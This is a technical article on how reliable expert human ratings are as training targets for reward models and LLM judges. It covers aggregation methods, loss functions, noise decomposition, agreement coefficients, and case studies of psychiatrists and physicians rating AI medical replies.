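# Reliability of human expert ratings as training targets for learned evaluators

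## How expert ratings become the training target of an evaluator

A learned evaluator is a model that scores pieces of work, or picks the better of two, and that its developers have either fitted to human ratings or checked against them. The work is usually the output of another AI system, such as an answer to a medical question or a draft contract. A reward model is a learned evaluator used to train that other system. It takes a request and a response and returns a number, and training adjusts the other system so that its responses earn higher numbers. An LLM judge is a large language model that grades outputs according to written instructions, often with a list of criteria called a rubric. An LLM judge can also serve as a reward model. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026), a study of systems that predict criminal sentences, used an LLM judge's grades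 as the training reward.

Reward models are a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant that follows instructions. Learned evaluators also grade benchmarks. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals from 44 occupations to compare AI work with human work on realistic tasks. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so the team also trained a cheaper grading model. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement among the experts themselves.

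Automatic judges are also attractive for monitoring because they can read everything and pass doubtful cases to a person. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) sets this benefit against the cost of expert time. The idea has spread quickly in medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) covers 134 studies. Judges and clinicians showed moderate to strong agreement in many settings, but agreement varied considerably by task, rubric and model.

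Experts are involved because much valuable work has no answer key. Running a program shows whether it works, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy, the two cases in the Chinese news report *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 凤凰网, 2026). AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work in their fields looks like.

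Sometimes a true answer exists but nobody will ever learn it. A doctor who prefers one treatment, for example, cannot observe how the same patient would have fared on the other. In other cases there is no true answer, as when a court decides what sentence fits a crime. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, take this distinction between predictive and evaluative judgements from *Noise* (2021), a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Someone building an evaluator faces much the same problem in both cases, because the ratings are all there is to train on and no outside record would expose a mistake in them.

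### From outputs to targets

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, documented the whole process from raw outputs to a trained reward model. They sampled requests from logs of real chatbot conversations, balancing the sample by topic and complexity or by language. Two different models from a pool of 17 answered each request. Three to five people then independently rated each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie, and justified their ratings in a sentence or two. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. The resulting dataset has just over 40,000 pairs.

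The researchers could have asked for a separate score for each response instead, and the choice of format matters. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected both formats for the same responses. When two responses had the same helpfulness score on a five-point scale, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) had 33 computer science students do both tasks on the same material at different times. The students agreed with each other about equally well in the two formats, but the preference implied by a student's own scores matched that student's direct choice (first, second or neither) only 60% of the time. This suggests that scores and comparisons capture somewhat different things, though the students were not experts and the instructions left "quality"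 deliberately vague, so a trained panel might produce a higher figure.

Dataset builders then combine several ratings into one target, the number or label that the evaluator will learn to predict. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that were closest together, averaged them and rounded to a whole number. They discarded any pair for which those three ratings spread over more than two points, such as a pair rated −3, −1, 2 and 3, and left ties out of training. When a similar method was applied to the 2024 dataset, the filter removed 10% of the tasks, and 22% of the remaining tasks were ties. An agreement coefficient, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, was 0.489 for the raw ratings. It rose to 0.843 after the filter and to 0.878 without the ties, although no rater had changed a rating. A reader who sees only the last figure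 will think the task much easier than the raters found it.

Other teams take a majority. In the sentencing study, three legal experts scored 200 cases from 1 to 10, and the researchers used the majority score where there was one and the median otherwise. With three raters, this is always the median, because a score that two of them share is the middle one. The median ignores how far away an outlying score is, which limits the influence of an eccentric rater but also of a lone expert who has spotted a real error. The researchers used the combined scores to choose the model closest to the experts from three candidates, not to train the judge.

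The cheapest method is to use a single rater, but it is hard to know how common this is. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) found that publications introducing such benchmarks are often vague about whether more than one person labelled each question.

### Fitting the model

When the targets are scores, developers usually train the evaluator to minimise the squared error:

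$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SE}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(r_\theta(x_i,y_i)-t_i\bigr)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of rated responses, $x_i$ is the request, $y_i$ is the response to it, and $t_i$ is the target built from the experts' ratings. The evaluator's score is $r_\theta(x_i,y_i)$, and $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers in the evaluator, which training changes to make $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SE}}$ small. A score that misses its target by one point has a squared error of 1, and a score that misses by two points has a squared error of 4. In the models of Wang and colleagues, $r_\theta$ is a large language model with one extra layer that converts its internal representation of the response into a number.

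Comparisons call for something else, because the data contain no scores to aim at. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, trace to the ranking of sports teams. It assumes that each contestant has a hidden strength and that the gap in strength fixes the odds of winning. For two responses to the same request $x$, with $y_w$ the one that the raters preferred and $y_l$ the other,

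$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\bigl(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "beats", $P$ is a probability, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choice the raters actually made, averaged over all $N$ pairs:

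$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\bigl(r_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i})-r_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\bigr)$$

If the evaluator scores both responses equally, $\sigma(0)=0.5$ and the loss for the pair is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the evaluator scores the preferred response two points higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if it scores it two points lower. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change the loss, because the formula uses only the difference between scores, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. Bradley–Terry scores can therefore rank two legal memos without showing whether either is good enough to send.

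This model is an odd fit for reward modelling because it is borrowed from sport, where teams play many matches. On the public leaderboard that Sun and colleagues use for contrast, each chatbot had taken part in over 26,000 comparisons on average, whereas a response in a reward model's training data is typically compared with only one other, once. No response has a long record in which a bad verdict would average out, so the evaluator has to generalise from similar responses.

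The choice between squared error and Bradley–Terry loss seems to matter less than the ratings. Wang and colleagues compared the two on matched data using RewardBench, a test of reward models. Squared error on helpfulness scores reached 93.0%, and the best Bradley–Terry variant trained from scratch reached 92.7%. On the hardest conversational part of the test, models trained on three older sets of ratings scored no higher than 60% (guessing gives 50%), while a model trained on the more carefully collected HelpSteer2 ratings exceeded 80%. The older datasets also differ in their requests and responses, so label noise probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

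### What goes into a single rating

To see what can go wrong with a target, it helps to split a rating into parts:

$$X_{iro}=\mu+q_i+s_r+p_{ir}+e_{iro}$$

$X_{iro}$ is the score that rater $r$ gives item $i$ on occasion $o$, and $\mu$ is the average of all scores. Item quality, $q_i$, is how far the item lies above or below that average. The severity term, $s_r$, is the rater's general shift, negative for a harsh rater and positive for a lenient one. The rater-by-item effect, $p_{ir}$, is the rater's lasting reaction to a particular item, apart from that general shift. The occasion effect, $e_{iro}$, is whatever would differ if the same person rated the same item on another day. The equation closely resembles those in generalisability theory, a branch of the statistics of testing that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies to people's scores on work tasks. The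 Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* has a simpler version, with one term for the item, one for the rater, and random noise for the rest.

In the invented ratings below, two experts score two financial memos out of ten.

| Rating | Quality ($\mu+q_i$) | Severity ($s_r$) | Rater-by-item ($p_{ir}$) | Occasion ($e_{iro}$) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
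| Ana, memo 1 | 7 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 7 |
| Ana, memo 2 | 5 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 7 |
| Ben, memo 1 | 7 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 7 |
| Ben, memo 2 | 5 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Ben, memo 2, a month later | 5 | −1 | −1 | +2 | 5 |

A real dataset contains only the last column. In that column, Ana and Ben agree perfectly about memo 1, but Ana is lenient and dislikes something about it, while Ben is harsh and likes it. Averaging their first readings gives the correct qualities, 7 and 5, because the errors in this example were chosen to cancel. An evaluator trained only on Ana's ratings would learn that the memos are equally good.

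Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein have names for these terms. Level noise is disagreement from stable differences in severity, and Kejriwal and colleagues compute it as the standard deviation of the raters' average scores. Ana averages 7 and Ben, on first readings, 5, which gives a level noise of 1. Pattern noise comes from the rater-by-item effects and is also 1 here. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, set out the book's rule for adding them, which works on squares:

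$$\text{system noise}^2=\text{level noise}^2+\text{pattern noise}^2$$

So the squared system noise, the total for the panel, is 2. Occasion noise is the variation in one person's judgements of the same item, as when Ben moves from 3 to 5. The book counts it as part of pattern noise. For evaluators, it is clearer to reserve "pattern noise" for the stable part and add occasion noise as a third squared term, because lasting differences of opinion and temporary variation need different remedies.

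Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a workplace performance rating relates to the employee's actual performance, and that the rest is noise of these kinds.

Comparisons remove the harshness term. When Ben compares the memos, his harshness applies to both and cancels out, but his taste still affects the difference. On first readings, he puts memo 1 four points ahead and Ana rates the two equally, while the true gap is two points. Averaging over more raters reduces every rater term, provided that their errors are independent.

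### Agreement and correctness

Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between items rather than between raters or occasions. Validity is how well the ratings capture the quality they are supposed to measure. Reliable ratings can still be wrong, like the readings of a bathroom scale that always shows five pounds too many.

The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog has a real case. Google needed people to decide whether advertisements broke its policies, and had too few experts for the volume, so generalists did most of the work, some with old labelling tools and some with new ones. The generalists with the old tools agreed with one another more than the experts did among themselves. They also flagged more advertisements than the experts. The group with the new tools was less consistent, yet its pooled verdicts came much closer to the experts' pooled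 verdicts. A team that picked its raters by agreement alone would have picked the wrong group. (Wrong by the experts' lights, that is. The comparison could not reveal a mistake that the experts shared.)

Statistically, $q_i$ is the average verdict that an unlimited number of similar raters would give, so it includes any error they all share. Wahid and colleagues give the example of three cancer doctors who outline a tumour on a scan and all miss the same edge. Average squared error is bias² + noise², and a shared miss is all bias, so adding more doctors with the same training would not help. Averaging a panel of model judges also preserves their common error, and the judges' scores alone cannot identify it, as Afrin and Shihab showed according to *Decision System Engineering* (2026). *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites two small judges whose grades were highly repeatable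 but only weakly correlated with a human panel's. Even high agreement with experts does not prove that a judge responds to the same qualities as they do, which is one reason *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) argues against treating agreement as sufficient grounds to drop human review.

The difficulties with expert ratings affect different terms of the equation. Disagreement between experts appears in $s_r$, $p_{ir}$ and $e_{iro}$. Tacit criteria are standards that experts apply but do not or cannot state. Those private to one expert affect $p_{ir}$ and look like noise, even when the expert has good reasons for them. If the whole panel shares the criteria, they affect $q_i$, and the ratings look consistent although nobody has written down what they measure. Drift, a lasting change in an expert's judgements, changes terms that the equation treats as fixed. If an expert grows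 stricter over a year, $s_r$ changes (severity drift), and if the expert starts to care about different qualities, $p_{ir}$ changes (criteria drift). When a whole profession changes its standards, $q_i$ changes as well, and a memo rated in January and again in December can give an evaluator two different targets for the same text.

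## Measuring agreement between raters

A single score can't be split into quality, severity and the rest. To estimate the size of those parts, researchers have several people rate the same items and compute how closely the ratings match. Different agreement statistics can give very different results on the same ratings, so "agreement was 0.6" means little unless the reader knows which statistic was used.

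### Labels and the problem of chance

Percent agreement is the share of items that two raters label the same way. It is easy to understand, but chance agreement inflates it. In an example from The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, two people are asked whether pictures show a guitar. If each ignores the pictures and rolls a die, answering yes only on a six, they agree 72% of the time.

Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, now called Cohen's kappa:

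$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the chance agreement, which is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but kept the same label frequencies. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. Suppose two experts each pass or fail the same 100 pieces of work and disagree on ten.

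| | Failures rare | Failures common |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 90 | 45 |
| Both fail | 0 | 45 |
| Split, five each way | 10 | 10 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 90.5% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |

Suppose two experts each rate 100 items and disagree on ten, so their observed agreement is 0.90. If failures are rare and each expert passes 95 items and fails 5, chance agreement is $0.95^2+0.05^2=0.905$, and kappa is $(0.90-0.905)/(1-0.905)\approx-0.05$. If failures are common and each expert passes half the items, the same ten disagreements give a kappa of 0.80. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) reports that the paradox has led some researchers to propose replacements for kappa and others to suggest dropping it altogether.

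The low kappa is more reasonable than it looks, because each expert failed five items and they never failed the same one. The ratings therefore give no evidence that the experts recognise the same bad work, which is what an evaluator meant to catch rare errors would have to learn from them. They also don't show that the experts can't do this, because the sample contained so few items that might deserve to fail. Publishing the four counts along with kappa lets readers see how few failures there were and that none overlapped.

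For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) coded what research papers reported about their human annotators. So few papers gave the annotators' country of origin that the coders' chance-corrected agreement on this item was negative. The researchers attributed this to the shortage of positive cases, not to real disagreement. The coders agreed perfectly on whether papers reported the annotators' political orientation, because none did.

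### Scores on a scale

Plain kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as complete disagreement, just like a 1 against a 5. Quadratic weighted kappa, for two raters who give ordered scores, uses squared distances instead, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one:

$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The observed disagreement, $D_o$, is the average squared difference between the two raters' scores for the same item. The expected disagreement, $D_e$, is the average squared difference when every score from one rater is paired with every score from the other, regardless of item. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports values of 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs of chatbot responses with four ratings each, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

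Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, $1-D_o/D_e$, but it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It also accepts different distance measures, so it can be used for labels, ranks and numbers. The important difference from weighted kappa is in $D_e$. Weighted kappa uses random pairs with one score from each rater, while alpha pools all the scores, so a random pair can contain two from the same rater. Alpha does this because it assumes that raters are interchangeable, as Wong and colleagues explain.

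The intraclass correlation, or ICC, suits numerical scores and comes closest to the definition of reliability as a share of variation. In terms of the parts of a rating,

$$\text{ICC}(2,1)=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{pe}^2},\qquad \text{ICC}(2,k)=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+(\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{pe}^2)/k}$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance of item quality and $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of severity. The last term, $\sigma_{pe}^2$, combines the rater-by-item and occasion effects, which nobody can separate unless the raters score some items twice. The 2 refers to a statistical model in which both the items and the raters are random samples from larger populations. The second number is how many ratings go into each score. ICC(2,1) is therefore the figure to look at when an evaluator's targets come from single ratings, and ICC(2,k) when each target is an average of $k$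 ratings. Quoting ICC(2,k) for a dataset of single ratings makes the targets look better than they are.

Both versions measure absolute agreement, so differences in severity between raters lower the coefficient. A consistency ICC leaves out $\sigma_s^2$, which is reasonable if every expert scores every item and only the ranking matters, because a harsh expert then lowers all the items equally. In most large datasets, different experts score different items, so an item can get a low score merely because a harsh expert scored it. Absolute agreement is the better measure for these datasets and whenever scores are compared with a fixed pass mark.

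To see how much the choice of agreement measure matters, suppose a lenient expert scores four reports 4, 4, 5 and 5, and a harsh expert scores the same reports 2, 2, 3 and 3. The two experts rank the reports identically, but the harsh expert scores each one two points lower.

| Coefficient | Suitable data | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Labels, together with the raw counts | 0% |
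| Cohen's kappa | Labels from two raters | 0 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | Ordered scores from two raters | 0.11 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared distance) | Labels, ranks or numbers, any number of raters, gaps allowed | −0.40 |
| ICC(2,1) | Numerical scores used singly | 0.14 |
| ICC(2,k), with $k=2$ | Numerical scores averaged over $k$ raters | 0.25 |
| Consistency ICC, single rater | Numerical scores, every rater scoring every item | 1.00 |

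The two scores for a report always come from different experts and always lie two points apart, so $D_o$ is 4. For alpha, $D_e$ is only 2.86, because a random pair from the pool often contains two scores from the same expert, and those are close together. Alpha is therefore negative, at $1-4/2.86=-0.40$. For weighted kappa, every random pair contains one score from each expert, so $D_e$ is 4.5 and the result is slightly positive. Weighted kappa can fall below zero only if one rater's scores tend to go down as the other's go up, whereas alpha can be negative even when the raters rank everything identically.

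A negative alpha can result from differences in raters' severity, so it does not necessarily mean that they rank items in opposite orders. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate chatbot replies and found an alpha of −0.203 on one criterion. They interpreted this to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. But one of the three had given 92% of the replies a 2, and ICC(2,1) for the same ratings was 0.087. ICC(2,1) can be above zero only if the raters' scores tend, on average, to rise and fall together at least weakly, so a difference in severity explains the negative alpha better than opposite rankings do.

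### What averaging can buy

Adding up the scores of $k$ raters multiplies the variance due to quality by $k^2$, but the variance of independent errors only by $k$. The average of a panel is therefore more reliable than one rater's score. Charles Spearman and William Brown each published the formula for the gain in 1910:

$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\rho_1}$$

Here $\rho_1$ is the reliability of a single rater, and $\rho_k$ is the reliability of the average of $k$ raters. The psychiatrists' overall ICC(2,1) was about 0.27. With three raters the formula gives $0.81/1.54$, or about 0.53, which matches the value Jafari and colleagues report for their panel's average. A reliability of 0.80 would take 11 raters, and 0.90 would take 25. Most projects use far fewer. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined studies in which people judged long machine-written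 texts, and found that three was both the median and the most common number of raters.

The formula assumes that raters err independently around one shared standard. Raters who discuss their judgments no longer err independently. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers choosing the better of two summaries agreed 73% of the time overall, but about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons. With the higher figure, the formula would give an almost perfect reliability for the average, even if discussion had led the group to a shared mistake. The assumption of a shared standard can also fail. If half of a profession prizes caution and the other half prizes candour, a larger panel gives a more stable average of the two views, but perhaps one that nobody in the profession would defend.

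### Where the cut-offs come from

Many papers compare their coefficients with fixed thresholds. The practice of calling an ICC below 0.40 "poor" comes from guidelines and rules of thumb that Domenic Cicchetti published in 1994 for standardised psychological tests. The thresholds for alpha come from Klaus Krippendorff's work on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and other media. Jafari and colleagues cite a 2004 article by Krippendorff for the rule that an alpha below 0.67 is too low to support conclusions and one of at least 0.80 is good. On the scale for kappa that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977, "substantial" agreement begins just above 0.60.

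These thresholds are best read as conventions, since nobody derived them from the needs of a learned evaluator. The lenient and harsh experts above would meet every threshold on the consistency ICC but none on alpha. Rare labels can push kappa below any threshold. Typical agreement values also depend on the subject. Wong and colleagues put them between 0.2 and 0.4 for judgements of toxic comments, and in a large study of emotions in faces more than 80% of the values were below 0.6. How much agreement is needed depends on how the ratings will be used. Errors that would ruin a verdict on one medical answer may largely average out when a developer compares two systems over thousands of answers.

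The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog suggests instead rejecting ratings if differences between raters explain more of the variation than differences between items. This test at least uses the data in hand, but it too would reject the ratings of the four reports, even though subtracting each expert's average score would remove the disagreement completely.

### Agreement between groups

All of these coefficients describe one group of raters, and another group might be just as consistent while giving different ratings. Wong and colleagues therefore propose having a second group rate the same items and measuring agreement across the groups, which they call cross-replication reliability. The formula is again one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but each pair contains one rating from group $X$ and one from group $Y$. They tried it on four million judgements of facial expressions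 in videos, made by paid raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. These raters were not experts, but two schools within a profession could also be internally consistent and still disagree with each other.

For the label "contentment", kappa was 0.45 among raters in Mexico City and 0.64 among raters in Kuala Lumpur, but −0.03 between the two cities. A team with raters in only one of these cities would have had no reason to suspect that its ratings reflected how people there understand the word.

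"Awe" shows a different pattern. Kappa was about 0.12 within Mexico City and within Budapest, and 0.08 between them. Noisy raters can't agree closely with anyone, so a low figure between groups need not mean that the groups have different standards. To allow for this, the researchers divide by the reliability within each group:

$$\text{normalised }\kappa_x=\frac{\kappa_x(X,Y)}{\sqrt{\text{IRR}_X}\,\sqrt{\text{IRR}_Y}}$$

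In this formula $\kappa_x(X,Y)$ is the agreement between the groups, and $\text{IRR}$ (inter-rater reliability) is the kappa within each. For "awe" the result is 0.69. This approximates the correlation between the two cities' average scores after removing the noise in those averages. It suggests that the two cities had broadly similar ideas of awe and that individual raters applied them inconsistently. If one group consists of experts, the same calculation shows how well the other group can substitute for them. Google used it this way to compare its generalists with its policy experts.

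### How often researchers report agreement

Papers on training from human feedback often don't report agreement between raters, although nobody seems to have a firm count. Jafari and colleagues write that most methodology sections in the major papers omit agreement statistics. They give no figure and cite *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a broad survey of the method's flaws.

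Some influential papers report agreement between raters as raw percentages. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so these figures correspond to kappas of roughly 0.54 and 0.46. Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites 72.6% agreement among labellers in a later project on following instructions. That team had screened its labellers partly for agreement with the researchers, which probably raised the figure.

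The best counts of how often studies report agreement come from related work on language models. Mei and colleagues read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long generated texts. Only 46% of the papers reported any agreement statistic, rising to 51% among those that mentioned more than one rater. Papers that used human ratings to check LLM judges were not noticeably better documented. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers. They found that studies evaluating models were less likely to report quality controls, including agreement, than studies building datasets. Some of these teams may have measured agreement without publishing the results.

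Outsiders can rarely measure rater agreement themselves, because they need the individual ratings and information about who gave them. According to the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

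## How much experts disagree, and about what

A few projects have published enough detail about individual experts' ratings for others to check why an agreement coefficient is low. These projects cover mental health, general medicine, peer review and professional reports, and agreement among their experts ranges from barely above chance to nearly perfect.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

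Jafari and colleagues tested whether specialists agree about the quality and safety of chatbot replies to people in distress. They wrote 90 messages covering ten risks, such as supporting suicidal thoughts or going along with a delusion, and varied how serious the problem was and how openly the writer described it. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) answered each message. Three certified psychiatrists then scored all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, without knowing which model had written them. The psychiatrists had first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, scoring practice examples and discussing their disagreements.

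The table gives each psychiatrist's average score on each criterion, along with the level noise and the single-rater reliability, ICC(2,1).

| Criterion | A | B | C | Level noise | ICC(2,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.74 | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.34 | 0.161 |
| Magnitude of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.32 | 0.186 |
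| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.23 | 0.204 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.51 | 0.204 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.33 | 0.256 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.29 | 0.274 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.16 | 0.295 |

Reliability was poor on every criterion, falling below the customary cut-off of 0.40. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised it to between 0.22 and 0.56. Some of the disagreement came from level noise, meaning differences in how severely the psychiatrists rated overall, which was highest on the least reliable criterion and lowest on the most reliable one.

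To compare topics, the researchers used the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the three scores from their mean. It is 0.44 if two psychiatrists give a 4 and the third a 5, and 0.67 if they give a 3, a 4 and a 5. The psychiatrists disagreed most on replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations (0.602), followed by those that risked supporting suicidal thoughts (0.598), self-harm (0.566) and delusions (0.564). They disagreed least on replies about ADHD (0.461).

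Jafari and colleagues stress that experts disagreed most on topics where mistakes are most dangerous. The ranking fits this, but the gap between suicide and ADHD is only 0.14 of a point, with 36 replies in each group. The p-value of about 0.02 is for that one pair of topics out of 45 possible pairs. If the researchers chose the pair after seeing the ranking, the p-value overstates the evidence.

### Is the disagreement irreducible?

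The researchers interviewed each psychiatrist after the ratings were complete. Psychiatrist A first checked whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed the replies that could not. B cared most about whether the reader would seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure. C stressed the reader's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot can't know, and wanted the chatbot to state its limits explicitly.

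Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed about principles, and that neither more calibration nor more raters would resolve the disagreement. On this view, averaging the scores produces a training target that matches no psychiatrist's idea of good care. The paper's main example is the boundaries criterion, which had a negative alpha. It reports that when psychiatrist A gave a reply a 4, psychiatrist C gave it a 2 in 96% of cases. But C gave a 2 in 92% of all cases, so knowing that A gave a 4 hardly helps to predict C's score.

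A rater who gives almost every item the same score, for whatever reason, provides little information about which items are better, and this has a large effect on the ICC. The ICC's numerator, the variance due to quality, depends on how strongly the scores of each pair of raters rise and fall together, averaged over the three pairs. Two of those pairs include C and can contribute very little, so the average would be only about a third of the value for A and B, even if A and B agreed well. The researchers have released the ratings, so anyone can compute the ICC for A and B alone.

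The wording of the scale explains much of C's behaviour. A 2 on boundaries meant the reply had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment. A 4 meant it stated its role clearly and recommended professional care when warranted. A reply that recommends seeing a doctor but never says it comes from an AI fits half of each description, so the wording supports both C's reading and A's. C gave high grades only to replies with an explicit reminder that the writer was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

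Two yes/no questions could replace this criterion: does the reply disclose that it comes from an AI, and does it recommend professional care when needed? The psychiatrists would probably agree on most of the answers. They would still disagree about whether a chatbot must always make the disclosure. That disagreement is about values, and a developer could settle it openly as policy instead of having an evaluator learn a compromise from hundreds of averaged scores.

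The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the harm scales, and another part of its argument depends on that direction. In their discussion, Jafari and colleagues treat high scores as signs of greater harm. Because C had the highest average harm scores, they describe C as finding the replies both more harmful and less helpful than the other psychiatrists did, and they attribute this to a unified clinical outlook. But in the rubric, which raters had on screen as they worked, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. If the psychiatrists followed it, C saw less harm in the replies than the other two did, but judged them harshly on empathy and boundaries. That could still be a coherent position, but it isn't the one the paper describes.

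The rubric's direction also helps explain why the harm scores were so unreliable. C's average for likelihood of harm was 4.78 out of 5, so at least 78% of the scores must have been 5s. When nearly every reply looks harmless, raters have little variation in quality to agree about.

The design leaves other explanations open too. Each psychiatrist scored each reply once, so some of the disagreement may be occasion noise. Only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, so the data cannot separate the effect of an outlook from that psychiatrist's habits. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that further calibration might have helped. The interviews show that the psychiatrists hold different views about good care, but not how much of the variation in scores those views produced. "Irreducible" is too strong a word for the disagreement that remains after accounting for an ambiguous criterion, a rater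 whose scores barely varied and a crowded scale.

Experts in two other studies agreed more on broadly similar material. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support replies. Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.80 for a quality called Soothe, 0.69 for Reframe and 0.40 for Endorse, though with only 60 replies the value for Endorse could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports a median kappa of 0.58 among experts across the components of empathy they rated. Quadratic weighted kappa falls when raters differ in severity, as ICC(2,1) does, so the two measures can reasonably be compared. The replies in these studies may have been easier to judge, but experts can evidently rate emotional support with more than minimal consistency.

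Psychiatrist B suggested that experts disagree partly because they picture different patients. The same reply can suit one patient and harm another, and a rater who knows nothing about the patient has to imagine one. "I might imagine a different person than you do," the psychiatrist said.

### Splitting up the variance in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 yes/no judgements by 186 physicians for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical AI. In each case, physicians judged whether one AI answer to one conversation met one of 34 criteria. Of the 29,511 cases, 94% were judged by exactly two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

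The method comes from generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. Anything about a measurement that could have been different, such as the rater, the criterion or the day, is a "facet", and the method estimates how much variance each facet contributes. A researcher can then use the estimates to predict how reliable the scores would be under another design, such as one with twice as many raters. The ICC is a simple case with raters as the only facet.

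Borgohain and Mariathas fitted this model:

$$y_{ir}=\mu+s_r+c_{k(i)}+\varepsilon_{ir}$$

The label $y_{ir}$ is 1 if physician $r$ judged that case $i$ met its criterion, and 0 otherwise. The overall pass rate is $\mu$, the physician's leniency or harshness is $s_r$, and $c_{k(i)}$ is how easy the case's criterion is to meet. The residual, $\varepsilon_{ir}$, is everything else. Physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the labels, criteria for 15.8%, and the residual for 81.8%.

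The 81.8% residual includes real differences between answers as well as disagreement among physicians, because the model has no term for the case. If one answer plainly meets a criterion and another plainly fails it, the difference between them adds to the residual even if all the physicians agree about both. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore overstate the noise when they equate the residual with pattern noise plus occasion noise.

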